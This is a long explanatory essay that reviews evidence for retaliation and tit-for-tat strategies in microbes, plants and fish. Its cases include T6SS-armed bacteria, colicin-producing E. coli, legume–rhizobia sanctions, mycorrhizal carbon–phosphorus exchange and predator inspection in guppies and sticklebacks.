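A two-for-one retaliator has two advantages over a random attacker besides the extra shot. It fires towards the cell that hit it, whereas a random attacker misses most of the time. It also saves energy by firing only when an enemy is within reach. Smith and colleagues removed these advantages from the model one at a time to see which mattered more.

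First the team slowed the retaliators' growth as much as the random attackers'. The retaliators still won, though by a smaller margin, no matter how much the weapon slowed growth, and even when it didn't slow growth at all. Then the team gave the retaliators back their growth advantage but made them fire from random points on their surface. This time the random attackers won, except when the weapon slowed growth severely. So for this weapon, retaliators benefit more from knowing where a hit came from than from knowing when to fire.

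Two-for-one retaliators, like one-for-one retaliators, lose to unarmed cells, which never set off the weapon and do not carry the burden of having one. With some combinations of firing rates and the weapon's burden on the cell, the strategies form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which random attackers beat unarmed cells, two-for-one retaliators beat random attackers, and unarmed cells beat two-for-one retaliators. No strategy then wins for good, which might help explain why bacteria differ so much in how they fire. Smith and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it depends on how large a burden they assumed the weapon to be.

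They also tested whether the result held when some strains shared immunity, when cheats carried the weapon's genes and its immunity but never fired, and when cells on a patch were more likely to be close relatives. In every case, two-for-one retaliation did at least as well as one-for-one retaliation and random attack.

### Does *P. aeruginosa* fire more than once?

The model implies that a successful retaliator needs to survive a hit, aim its reply and fire more than once. Earlier experiments had shown that *P. aeruginosa* does the first two. Nobody had counted how many times it fires back, so Smith and colleagues could test the third prediction, which they had made without knowing the answer.

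Researchers mixed *P. aeruginosa* with five times as many *V. cholerae*, attached fluorescent labels to the sheaths of both species' weapons, and took a picture every two seconds for five minutes. At 500 firing sites in *P. aeruginosa*, they counted between one and six shots per site, with a median of two. They saw no *V. cholerae* site fire twice in that time. *P. aeruginosa* did not fire at all when they mixed it with *V. cholerae* that had no working weapon.

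This is good evidence that *P. aeruginosa* retaliates with more than one shot. Smith and colleagues suggest calling its strategy "tits-for-tat". The median of two happens to match the strategy in the model, but only loosely, because the team counted shots per site rather than per incoming hit, and the bacteria fired only once at some sites.

The result also doesn't show that natural selection favoured repeated firing because it wins duels. The cell may keep building weapons at the damaged spot simply because the phosphate signal there outlasts the first shot. In that case, the ancestors of *P. aeruginosa* may never have retaliated one-for-one, and the fact that one-for-one retaliation loses would not explain why the species fires repeatedly.

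When the study came out in 2020, *P. aeruginosa* was the only species known to retaliate with a T6SS, and this still seems to be true. In 2024, George and colleagues contrasted its precise response with the "unregulated" assembly of the weapon in other Gram-negative bacteria. Some other species fire more often when damaged, but apparently in random directions, which in the model removes the main advantage of retaliating. Retaliators could be rare because they need toughness, aim and repeated fire together. With only one known case, though, it is hard to rule out chance, or the possibility that microbiologists have filmed too few species closely enough to notice others.

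### What the weapon really costs

The model of Smith and colleagues now seems to greatly overstate how much attacking slows a bacterium's growth. *Implications of proteome allocation constraints for understanding interbacterial antagonism* (Booth, 2026) estimates the slowdown from a cell's protein budget. A bacterium can make only so much protein, so building weapons leaves less for ribosomes, the machines that make new protein for growth. In *E. coli*, growth slows by about twice the share of protein that a cell diverts to other uses. A single T6SS takes up between 0.023% and 0.077% of a cell's protein, so it should slow growth by roughly 0.05% to 0.15%. The measured slowdown in *V. cholerae* that builds the weapon all the time is even smaller, about 0.025%. In the model, a random attacker that fires 50 times an hour grows 10% more slowly, which is 400 times the measured slowdown.

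This doesn't affect the success of two-for-one retaliation against random attackers, since it won even when carrying the weapon didn't slow growth. But retaliators lose to unarmed cells because carrying a weapon they never use makes them grow more slowly. If the difference in growth is tiny, the last step of the rock-paper-scissors cycle becomes close to a tie.

However, laboratory cultures may not reveal all the disadvantages of having the weapon. Booth describes experiments in which the T6SS of *Bacteroides fragilis*, a gut bacterium, put it at no visible disadvantage in culture but did in the guts of mice. The armed strain did well there while it had a vulnerable strain to kill. Without such a strain, a resistant strain that lacked a working weapon outcompeted it. Similarly, *V. fischeri* that did not make the weapon grew no faster under conditions like those in its squid host, but reached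 a higher final density. So the cycle could still operate in nature, though probably more slowly than the model suggests.

### Retaliation with toxins that spread

Many bacteria fight by releasing toxins into their surroundings. These include antibiotics and bacteriocins, which are proteins that mostly kill closely related strains. Such toxins don't need to be aimed, so bacteria that retaliate with them lack the main advantage of T6SS retaliators. In *The evolution of strategy in bacterial warfare*, Niehus, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) asked whether responding to an attack is still worthwhile.

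The model uses differential equations to track the food supply, two strains and the strains' toxins over 24 hours in a well-mixed patch. Each strain puts a share f of its effort into making toxin and grows more slowly by the same proportion, so a strain with f = 0.1 grows at 90% of its maximum rate. Some strains keep f constant, while others switch from one level to another when a signal passes a threshold. The signal can be a shortage of nutrients, a high density of the strain's own cells, or the rival's toxin. Bacteria can sense their own density by releasing a small molecule and responding to its concentration (quorum sensing), and they can sense a rival's toxin by the damage it does.

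All three kinds of regulation included strategies that could invade and replace every constant strategy. To compare the three, Niehus and colleagues set them against groups of one to nine constant producers, ranging from mild to very aggressive. Strains that responded to the rival's toxin had about 2.5 times the fitness of strains that used the other signals. Quorum sensing sometimes failed because the rival won before the strain switched on its own toxin. Strains that sensed nutrients attacked at the start and stopped as food ran low, whatever the rival was doing.

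Responding to the rival's toxin brings the biggest benefit at the end of the fight. Once the rival is dead and its toxin disappears, the strain stops producing its own toxin and puts those resources back into growth. When Niehus and colleagues cut the contests short, so that the winner had no time to benefit from this switch, the advantage over the other two signals disappeared. They therefore expect damage-triggered attack mainly where the winner of a fight can stay unchallenged for a long time. *E. coli* in the gut of a mammal is a plausible example.

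This result is compatible with those for the T6SS, where simple retaliation did poorly, because the successful strategies here do not return harm in equal measure. Among strains that all responded to toxin and evolved against each other, the best one invested 0.01 in toxin before an attack and 0.73 after it. The best constant producer invested 0.35. In both models, successful retaliators hit back hard. Toxin also builds up gradually in a mixed liquid, so a strain can usually detect an attack and respond before it loses all its cells, whereas a cell killed by a single T6SS needle cannot respond.

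The two studies are not independent, since the Oxford biologist Kevin Foster worked on both and they share many assumptions. Two-for-one retaliation with a T6SS is still an advantage when the weapon takes no resources to make or use, because the retaliation is aimed, but in the model of diffusing toxins, regulation has no advantage over constant production if the toxin takes no resources to make.

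### A real case in *E. coli*

*E. coli* retaliates in this way. Many strains make colicins, a kind of bacteriocin, and several colicins cut up the victim's DNA. DNA damage switches on a repair system called the SOS response, which also controls the colicin genes. *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare* (Granato and Foster, 2020) explains that a strain can therefore release its own colicins when another strain's colicins damage its DNA.

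*The Weak Shall Inherit* (2013) reports that the colicins that killed best also triggered the most colicin production in other strains, with a correlation of 0.84. Two colicins that cut DNA were more potent than two that punch holes in membranes. An attacker might therefore do better with a weaker toxin that provokes less retaliation. Niehus and colleagues suggest that selection may favour some "silent" toxins for this reason, such as ones that disrupt the voltage across a cell's membrane without triggering its stress responses.

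An *E. coli* cell has to burst to release its colicins, so a cell that retaliates cannot benefit. Its surviving relatives benefit instead, which makes this a case of kin selection. The sacrifice may be small, because Booth notes evidence that cells which burst in this way would have died anyway. No individual cell plays a repeated game, although the strain as a whole retaliates when attacked.

### Does retaliation bring peace?

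In Axelrod's tournaments, tit-for-tat did well because it led to long runs of cooperation. Niehus and colleagues found one situation in which retaliation among bacteria had a similar effect. When every strain in the population used its rival's toxin as the signal to attack, the strains evolved to make almost no toxin until they detected a rival's. Two such strains never provoked each other, and both grew well. Populations that relied on nutrients or quorum sensing instead did not become peaceful.

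The peace depended on meeting only strains of the same kind. Niehus and colleagues then ran a tournament of more than two million contests in which strategies based on all three signals evolved together. Strains that responded to toxin won again, but they were typically aggressive when they met another strain, and reduced their toxin only when the opponent was close to elimination. This mixed tournament is probably more realistic, because real communities contain many species with different weapons and triggers. The researchers concluded that reciprocation benefits bacteria by making their attacks efficient. Bacteria that reciprocate direct their effort against dangerous rivals and stop wasting it when those rivals are gone.

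The toxin-sensing strain stops attacking when its opponent stops, which resembles the forgiveness in tit-for-tat. But the opponent has usually stopped because it is dying, so no cooperation follows.

Retaliation could still make attackers evolve more restraint, even if individual fights end in death. The best evidence for this comes from Taillefer, Schattenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity optimizes trade-offs during adaptive deployment*. They studied a strain of *E. coli* that causes diarrhoea and carries a T6SS. When iron is scarce, about 60% of its genetically identical cells switch on the genes for the weapon and the rest leave them off. A cell's descendants tend to stay in the same state for several generations, but a group of only "on" or only "off" cells returns to the usual mixture within 15 to 20 generations.

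To find out what the "off" cells contribute, the team made one mutant with the genes permanently on and another with them permanently off, and mixed the two in different proportions. Mixtures with more "on" cells killed more of the harmless *E. coli* but suffered more deaths against *P. aeruginosa*. When the team put all three kinds of bacteria together, mixtures with more "on" cells killed more *P. aeruginosa* but again suffered more deaths. The harmless *E. coli* then survived better, because the cells that would have killed them had died.

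Taillefer and colleagues conclude that keeping some cells unarmed protects the population from retaliation. They tested several other explanations and found little support for them. The two mutants grew equally well, so the "off" cells were not saving energy. The "on" cells did not kill the "off" cells for food. In wax moth larvae, the population with every weapon switched on colonised best, which is evidence against the idea that the "off" cells help the strain hide from a host's immune system.

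The experiment shows that a retaliator can make attacking harmful to the attacker, which deterrence requires. It is weaker evidence that retaliation caused the mixture to evolve. In the two-species contest with *P. aeruginosa*, the team had three replicates and counted differences as significant at p < 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. The contests also lasted only four hours and used a single species of retaliator, which this *E. coli* may not meet often in a human gut.

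### When attackers eat their victims

Both models treat killing as a way to get rid of a competitor, but it can also provide food. *Antagonism as a foraging strategy in microbial communities*, by Stubbusch, Peaudecerf and colleagues (2025), reports experiments in which starving bacteria used the T6SS to break open their neighbours and grew on what leaked out.

The team kept two species of marine *Vibrio*, one armed and one unarmed, in tiny chambers under a microscope. In some experiments the only food was alginate, a carbon compound common in the sea. The unarmed species could digest it but the armed one could not, so the armed cells could grow only by killing. According to ASU News' *When bacteria get hungry, they kill — and eat — their neighbors* (2025), armed cells thrived in a nutrient-poor environment when potential prey were present, while cells with the weapon switched off could not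 grow.

The victims also broke down at different speeds, taking just under 20 minutes when both species could use the food and about 86 minutes when only the victims could (ETH Board, *Bacteria eat bacteria*). The researchers calculated that slow breakdown gives the attackers between 2 and 50 times as many nutrients. But fast breakdown is better for clearing a rival out of the way. Smith, Vettiger and colleagues found in *The evolution of the type VI secretion system as a disintegration weapon* that dead cells can pile up around an attacker and block its next shots unless its toxins make them burst quickly. Attackers may use different toxins depending on whether they are fighting over food or feeding on the victim, but this is still a hypothesis.

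If bacteria feed on the cells they kill, waiting to be attacked becomes a bigger disadvantage. A random attacker can feed on any vulnerable neighbour, including unarmed ones, whereas a strict retaliator gets food only from cells that attack it first. Adding feeding to the simulations would probably make one-for-one retaliation do even worse. It could also weaken two-for-one retaliation, although those retaliators would at least eat the attackers they kill.

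In the alginate experiment, the unarmed cells were not competing with the armed ones for food, so the armed cells' attacks on them were predation. A predator that spares its prey doesn't gain from the prey's restraint in return, so there is no mutual cooperation for a rule like tit-for-tat to protect.

*P. aeruginosa* can also feed in this way. *Cyanobacterial flocculation as a defence against bacterial predation* (2026) describes it growing in a medium where the only organic food came from *Synechocystis*, a photosynthetic bacterium. *P. aeruginosa* broke open the *Synechocystis* cells, partly with its T6SSs and partly with substances that work at a distance. A mutant without any of its three T6SSs survived but grew very slowly. The experiment shows that a species with a retaliatory weapon can still attack neighbours that have done it no harm. Because the mutant lacked all three T6SSs, the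 experiment doesn't show whether H1, the one that normally fires in response to damage, had fired without provocation.

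## Do microbes and plants return help as well as harm?

Microbes and plants exchange a lot of help, and in several of these exchanges the partner that supplies more also gets more. None of the best-studied cases is tit-for-tat, but the closest is how legumes treat the bacteria in their roots.

Other processes can produce a similar pattern. An organism may use partner choice, or it may sanction a poor supplier by treating it in a way that lowers its survival or reproduction. The return may also be automatic. A feeds B, B grows, and whatever B releases then feeds A, without either responding to what the other did. Biologists call this partner fidelity feedback. Because the two stay together, "aiding the partner helps self", as *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* puts it.

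### Yeast and ammonia

The most direct claim that a microbe returns help through tit-for-tat comes from Bayer's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Synthetic Regulation and Genetic Control of an Ecological Strategy* (2009). One chapter, *Yeast Use a Tit-For-Tat Strategy in Ammonia Metabolism to Establish Cooperation*, is about baker's yeast, which takes up ammonia as a source of nitrogen. A cell that uses ammonia efficiently grows slowly but leaves more for its neighbours. The chapter treats this as cooperation, and fast, wasteful growth as defection.

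The chapter compares ordinary (wild-type) yeast with two mutants that differ in how they control the main enzyme for using ammonia. One mutant grew fast and wastefully at every ammonia level, and the other grew slowly and efficiently. The wild type behaved like the efficient mutant above 2.5 grams of ammonia per litre and like the wasteful one below 1.25 grams. According to the chapter, plentiful ammonia suggests there are no competitors nearby, or only efficient ones, while a shortage suggests that other cells are wasting it. So the yeast starts by cooperating, by growing efficiently, and defects once its neighbours seem to have defected.

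To see whether this strategy could spread, the researchers mixed wild-type cells with the wasteful mutant in different proportions, at 1,000 cells per millilitre. They shook the cultures for 48 hours, until growth stopped, and then identified the strain of 96 colonies from each. The wild type's share rose when it began as less than 30% of the cells, but barely changed when it began as more than half. The chapter concludes that tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors, even in a well-mixed liquid.

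The measure of fitness weakens this result. It is the natural logarithm of the wild type's final share divided by its initial share, and a strain that starts with 90% of the cells has almost no room to increase. Suppose the wild type outgrew the mutant fivefold in every mixture. The formula would give:

| Wild type's share at the start | Share at the end | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 1.02 |
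| 50% | 83% | 0.51 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.08 |

The wild type may simply have been the better strain in that flask. A strain with the same advantage in every mixture would seem to do very well when rare and hardly better than its rival when common, which is roughly what the chapter reports.

It is also unclear why the wild type gained at all. Both strains drew on the same ammonia, so any that the wild type saved was equally available to the mutant. The wild type's share could rise only if it grew faster or survived better than the mutant, yet the mutant grew fastest at every ammonia level in the growth tests. Bayer's abstract describes a trade-off between growing well when ammonia is abundant and growing well when it is scarce, which may explain the gain. The researchers had picked the wasteful mutant for its success in abundant ammonia, so the wild type may have caught up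 as the supply ran out. Tit-for-tat could not have won this way, because it never outscores its partner and gains only when its players meet one another, and in a shaken flask every cell meets the same mixture.

The label also fails for a simpler reason. In the growth tests, the wild type still switched when the researchers grew each strain alone and set the ammonia level themselves. A yeast cell responds the same way whether a wasteful neighbour, its own descendants or an experimenter caused the shortage. The chapter acknowledges that the cells are not in pairwise contests and that efficiency varies by degrees. It describes a response to a resource, which is not a sanction, partner choice or feedback from a partner's growth either.

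The claim does not seem to have been published in a journal, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The preceding chapter of the thesis, *The Regulation of Noise in a Metabolic Gene Determines an Ecological Strategy* by Bayer, Hoff and colleagues, has a note that a paper was in review. The tit-for-tat chapter has no such note, and the thesis abstract does not mention tit-for-tat.

### Bacteria that evolved to feed each other

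There is much better evidence that microbes can evolve to help one another even when helping lowers their own fitness. For *Reciprocal Fitness Feedbacks Promote the Evolution of Mutualistic Cooperation* (2020), Preussger, Giri and colleagues grew two mutants of *E. coli* together. One could not make the amino acid tyrosine and the other could not make tryptophan, so each depended on what the other leaked. At first they barely grew. The team kept 12 of these cultures in shaken liquid for 80 days, fewer than 150 generations, and moved a sample of each to fresh medium every few days.

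In two of the cultures, the bacteria regained the ability to make everything they needed. In the other ten, both mutants still depended on each other, and the cultures had become about seven times as dense. The density of ordinary *E. coli* kept in the same way rose only 1.2-fold. The evolved strains released more of the amino acid their partner lacked, to their own detriment. When the team grew them alone and supplied the missing amino acid, nearly all did worse than their ancestors.

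This is surprising in a shaken liquid, where a cell should be able to save its own resources and benefit from what other cells share. But between 68% and 97% of the cells lived in clusters averaging 45 thousandths of a millimetre across, so they were not really mixed. A cell that fed its neighbours in a cluster got more back from them when they grew.

The team tested this by adding evolved cooperators to a culture of ancestral cells, with one cooperator for every 20 ancestral competitors. In three days, some of the cooperators became about as common as their competitors. They gained much less when a filter separated them from the partner strain, although the filter let amino acids through. The strain that lacked tryptophan still improved slightly behind the filter, so part of its success came from coping better with starvation.

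The feedback that Preussger and colleagues found is automatic. The evolved cells don't need to measure what a partner supplies, and they apparently keep overproducing without a partner, whereas a tit-for-tat player would stop. *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability*, a follow-up using these strains, likewise describes the cooperation as disadvantageous wherever its benefits are absent. Such exchanges may often start by chance, because a bacterium that feeds another can benefit from the recipient's waste without any new mutation. *Prevalent emergence of reciprocity among cross-feeding bacteria* reports that this is common.

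Some microbes do adjust their help. *Pleiotropic mutations can rapidly evolve to directly benefit self and cooperative partner* describes a yeast strain that needs lysine and releases hypoxanthine, which its partner needs. The strain released hypoxanthine faster with a little lysine than with none. In a mixed culture, this would direct more help to a partner that supplies lysine. But as with ammonia, the trigger is the chemical itself, so lysine added by a researcher has the same effect.

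Bacteria can also evolve defences against a cheat. Infection Control Today's *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (2011) describes an experiment by Pauline Manhes and Gregory Velicer on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose starving cells gather to form spores. The cheat did not make a signal needed for this but used the one others made. Manhes and Velicer mixed it with cooperators over 20 cycles and let only the cooperators evolve.

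Many of the cooperators' descendants evolved to harm this cheat, and when they were present, their ancestors made far more spores alongside it. Some of the evolved populations became cheats themselves. The researchers had not found the mechanism, so the descendants may harm this strain regardless of what it does. The change also took generations, whereas tit-for-tat changes behaviour from one encounter to the next.

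### Legumes and the bacteria in their roots

Peas, soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen gas into ammonia the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply.

*Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons why strains that fix no nitrogen might do well. First, plants pick up rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them from a parent, so what is good for the plant is not always good for the bacteria. Second, several strains usually infect the same plant, so one strain can live on a host that the others supply with nitrogen.

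In 2003 a team from the University of California, Davis, and the University of Edinburgh tested what happens to such bacteria by forcing soybean rhizobia to cheat. They replaced the air around the nodules with argon, oxygen and only a trace of nitrogen, which cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal. The cheats and the comparison group came from the same strain, so they differed only in how much nitrogen they could supply. The team did this to whole plants, to one half of a root system, and to single nodules.

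At all three scales, rhizobia that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much, and fewer of them escaped into the surrounding sand or water. In the split-root experiment, rhizobia from working nodules also survived better in sand over the next five months.

The plant probably held the bacteria back by restricting their oxygen. Within 48 hours, the oxygen level inside the nitrogen-deprived nodules had fallen, and so had the rate at which oxygen could enter. If the plant had only cut off the bacteria's sugar, they would have used less oxygen and the level would have risen. Direct starvation from lack of nitrogen is less likely, because the team estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple in the ten days of the single-nodule experiment.

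Three members of that team, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), reported in *Measured sanctions* that the penalty grows as rhizobia fix less nitrogen. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, used nearly identical strains that differed in how well they fixed nitrogen. They found that a pea plant's treatment of a poor strain depended on how many of its nodules that strain occupied. By dividing the roots, they showed that the plant's response depends on a comparison across its whole root system.

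Some researchers have doubted whether these are sanctions. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* says that plants form more and larger nodules with preferred strains, but that it is "less clear" whether they actively penalise poor nodules. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand*, a 2023 review, lists cases in soybean and barrel medic, a relative of alfalfa, where mutant bacteria that fixed no nitrogen reproduced in the nodules as well as normal bacteria did. If that is typical, the plant may restrict a nodule without doing the bacteria much lasting harm.

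The plant may also be responding to its own needs. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) compared three treatments of barrel medic: bacteria with a broken nitrogen-fixation gene, normal bacteria in argon, and normal bacteria on a plant with plenty of nitrogen fertiliser. In all three, proteins involved in the partnership became scarcer in the nodules and some defence proteins became more common, which the study interprets as sanctioning. The well-fertilised plant had normal bacteria but did not need them. However, ample nitrogen can also reduce fixation, so this result doesn't fully separate the plant's need from the bacteria's performance.

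Preussger and colleagues suggest that automatic feedback could explain the results from legumes, since a partner that supplies less will tend to get less back. But it probably doesn't explain all of them, because it does not predict that a plant would reduce a nodule's oxygen, or that the fate of one nodule would depend on nodules elsewhere on the root. "Sanction" is a fair description of what soybeans and peas do, as long as it doesn't imply intention.

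Legumes come closer to tit-for-tat than the yeast does, because their response depends on what a particular group of bacteria supplies. But tit-for-tat copies one partner's last move without comparing that partner with others. It also resumes cooperating when the partner does. The 2003 experiments did not test whether legumes do this, because nitrogen was not restored to the deprived nodules.

A nodule sometimes contains more than one strain of rhizobia. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, infected peas with pairs of strains and found that the plants sanction whole nodules rather than single cells. So a strain's fate can depend on which other strain shares its nodule.

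### Plants and root fungi

Most land plants exchange carbon for nutrients with fungi that grow into their roots. Plants pass these fungi and their relatives about 3.58 billion tonnes of carbon a year, according to the University of Alberta's *Are plants and fungi trading carbon for nutrients?* (2024). In the most common type, the arbuscular mycorrhiza, the fungus branches inside root cells and supplies mainly phosphorus. Both plants and fungi can have several partners, so either side could in principle favour the better supplier.

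In 2011 a team that included Toby Kiers and Heike Bücking reported that plants and fungi both return help. The team used barrel medic, three closely related species of fungus, and carrot roots growing in Petri dishes, according to Newswise's *Study explores the roots of cooperation between plants and fungi*. The fungi differed in how readily they passed on phosphorus, and the team used isotopes of carbon and phosphorus to track what each partner sent, according to MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi*. The plants sent more carbohydrate to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus. In divided dishes, the fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbohydrate.

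This looked like an exchange in which neither side could exploit the other for long. The biologist Alastair Fitter, who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist that the finding contradicted the widely accepted view that the plant controls the partnership.

The main challenge to the idea of a market comes from Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues (2024), who compare it with "surplus carbon" hypotheses in *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?* According to these hypotheses, a plant that lacks nutrients cannot use all its sugar for growth, so the surplus flows to wherever sugar is being used. A fungus with plenty of phosphorus grows faster and draws more of this carbon. The plant would therefore send more carbon to the better supplier without responding to its performance.

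Some evidence from pines supports the suspicion that plants don't track partners. *Digging Deeper* describes how root tips with more nitrogen received more carbon whether or not a fungus had colonised them. The plant may simply send carbon where nitrogen is plentiful. However, pines have a different type of root fungus, which supplies more nitrogen than phosphorus, so the finding may not apply to the plants in the 2011 experiments.

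*Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of the exchange. A robot photographed fungi growing from carrot roots, typically every two hours. The team used about 100 million measurements of the fungal threads to estimate how much carbon the fungi used, which depends mainly on their volume, and how much phosphorus they absorbed, which depends on their surface area. On average, the root supplied about three grams of carbon for each gram of phosphorus.

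The ratio was much the same for five strains of fungus, even though some spread quickly and thinly and others slowly and densely. It also stayed nearly constant when the team cut the phosphorus supply. It changed only with the genetic type of the carrot root. Bisot and colleagues interpret this as a reciprocal exchange whose rate depends on the plant.

The ratio would stay steady if each side matched the other's supply, but a steady ratio does not prove that they do. The team estimated both flows from the same images, and a bigger fungus both uses more carbon and absorbs more phosphorus. They concluded that the way the network spreads would not produce a constant ratio by itself, at least over the first five days. But each root had only one fungus. *Plant choice between arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal species* (2024) points out that in this situation, more phosphorus makes the plant grow, and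 a bigger plant can return more carbon. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) found that this kind of feedback can keep the partnership stable without any mechanism against cheats.

Feedback of this kind protects a plant less well when it has several fungi, because one of them can take carbon while the others supply the phosphorus. The 2011 results matter most in this case, and partner choice is the best name for them. It is less certain whether plants also sanction fungi. Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026), in *From invitation to eviction*, would accept the term "sanction" only if a study measured what a fungus contributed, showed that the plant treated it worse for contributing less, and found that the fungus then grew or reproduced less.

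Korai and colleagues think that nobody has yet adequately shown that a plant assesses a fungus at each point where they exchange nutrients. Plants regularly dismantle these contact points, but this also happens during normal development. Losing one does not remove the fungus, which remains connected to the root elsewhere.

### Do microbes turn on a dying host?

Axelrod and Hamilton also made a prediction about disease in their 1981 article. If cooperation requires a high enough chance that the partnership will continue (w > c/b), a microbe that lives harmlessly in a healthy host may do better by exploiting the host once it is old or badly injured.

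Their examples included gut bacteria that cause dangerous infections after a wound perforates the gut, and *Candida albicans*, a usually harmless fungus that can make sick or elderly people ill. They also speculated about viruses that cause cancer, and about Down's syndrome, which is more common among the children of older mothers. They suggested that a chromosome in an ageing egg might "defect" and so avoid being discarded.

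Most of these examples have simpler explanations. Gut bacteria that spill into the abdomen do damage there whether or not they have changed their behaviour. *Candida* benefits when illness weakens a person's immune defences or when antibiotics kill competing bacteria. The chromosome errors seem to occur largely because the proteins that hold chromosomes together in an egg deteriorate over decades. Axelrod and Hamilton also mentioned the virus associated with Burkitt's lymphoma, but it is mostly dormant in the tumour cells, so the cancer does little to help it spread.

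Some bacteriophages fit the prediction much better. Phage lambda can insert its DNA into the chromosome of *E. coli*, and the bacterium then copies that DNA each time it divides. If the bacterium's own DNA is badly damaged, the SOS response that triggers the release of colicins also activates the phage, which multiplies, bursts the cell and infects other cells. The phage does well by leaving its host alone while the host is healthy, but escapes when the host may be about to die.

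The phage's strategy is conditional, but it is not tit-for-tat, because the phage responds to a sign that the partnership may end and not to anything the host did to it. A short partnership does not have to turn harmful. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, a theoretical study, notes that a microbe can benefit from helping its host even when they spend relatively little time together, as long as the benefits return to the microbe before they part.

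## Do fish and worms match their partner's last move?

Some of the most cited evidence for tit-for-tat comes from fish that approach predators together and from hermaphroditic fish and worms that take turns fertilising each other's eggs. The best case is a marine worm about 4 millimetres long, which gives its partner more eggs when the partner has given more. Laboratory studies retested the worms in 2018 and 2021. Fish that approach predators together adjust to each other, but it is still unclear whether each fish copies its partner's last move or just stays near its partner.

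### Approaching a predator

When a large fish appears near a shoal, a few small fish may leave the shoal and swim towards it in short bursts, which biologists call predator inspection. Hesse, Anaya-Rojas and colleagues (2015), in *Social deprivation affects cooperative predator inspection in a cichlid fish*, note that inspectors often go in pairs. Inspectors learn how dangerous the predator is at that moment, and according to *Fear of predation drives stable and differentiated social relationships in guppies*, fish that stay behind can also benefit by watching how the predator reacts. The fish in front is in more danger, so each would do better to let the other lead.

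Dugatkin and Alfieri (1991), in *Tit-For-Tat in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, describe this as a game. Inspection brings a benefit B to both fish, whichever of them does it. The danger amounts to C, which two inspectors share equally and a lone inspector faces in full. With B = 3 and C = 4, the fish that chooses the row receives:

| | Partner inspects | Partner stays back |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | B − C/2 = 1 | B − C = −1 |
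| **Stay back** | B = 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma as long as B is less than C but more than half of C. If the information is worth more, say B = 5, a fish gets 1 by going alone and 0 if nobody goes. It then does better to inspect even if its partner won't, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

Dugatkin and Alfieri's payoffs also do not quite meet their own definition of the prisoner's dilemma, which requires steady cooperation to do better than taking turns. Two fish that take turns going alone each alternate between 3 and −1, an average of 1 per visit, the same as they get by going together.

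### A mirror as a partner

In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski tested sticklebacks one at a time in a tank facing a live predator, with a mirror simulating a partner. When the mirror was parallel to the tank, the reflection swam forward beside the fish, like a partner sharing the risk. When the mirror was angled, the reflection fell behind and moved away as the fish advanced, like a partner hanging back.

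The sticklebacks went closer to the predator with the parallel mirror than with the angled one. Milinski interpreted this as tit-for-tat, with each short advance as a move. The fish cooperated by setting off towards the predator, and kept going only if the partner did too. Dugatkin used the same two kinds of mirror with wild-caught guppies from Trinidad and came to the same conclusion in *Do Guppies Play TIT FOR TAT during Predator Inspection Visits?* (1988).

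In 1990, Lazarus and Metcalfe questioned whether the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma and whether tit-for-tat was the only explanation. The same year, Masters and Waite questioned what should count as inspection and as evidence of tit-for-tat. The most obvious alternative to tit-for-tat is that small fish like to stay close together. A fish that wants company will keep swimming beside an image that keeps up, and will turn back when the image falls behind. It doesn't need to remember what its partner did or expect to meet it again.

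Milinski replied in the same year, defending the payoffs and the tit-for-tat interpretation. But the mirror experiments could not settle the matter, because a mirror image can't move independently of the fish. It can't hang back on one visit and keep up on the next, so the experiments couldn't show whether a fish forgives a partner that starts cooperating again. Each fish also had only one test.

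### Guppies with live partners

Dugatkin and Alfieri tried to answer the critics by using live partners. They put two male guppies in neighbouring lanes with a clear wall between them, facing a sunfish in the next tank. They recorded each guppy's position every five seconds for two and a half minutes. Each of the 20 guppies had three partners in turn, and met each one once a day for three days.

On the first day with a partner, one fish usually went closer to the predator than the other. On the second and third days, this leader dropped back to about the distance its partner had kept, while the partner stayed where it was. When the leader got a new partner, it moved forward again. Dugatkin and Alfieri saw this as retaliation followed by a fresh start. They argued that if the fish were just staying close together, the two should have moved towards each other.

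Some of the leader's retreat could be a statistical effect. The bolder fish on day one will often be having an unusually bold day, and will probably be less bold the next. But the same effect should have made the other fish move forward on average, and that fish did not.

The result doesn't quite fit tit-for-tat either. Suppose one guppy averages section 9 of the tank, close to the predator, on day one, and its partner averages section 5. If each copied the other's last move, they would swap places on day two and swap back on day three. In the experiment, only the leader adjusted. It seemed to follow the rule "go no further than your partner", while its partner did not move closer to the predator to match the leader.

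It is also unclear whether the leader was responding to its partner's past behavior. The partner kept roughly the same distance every day, so a leader that remembered yesterday's distance would end up in the same place as one that watched where its partner was today. A better test would make the partner bold one day and timid the next, to check whether the leader responded a day late.

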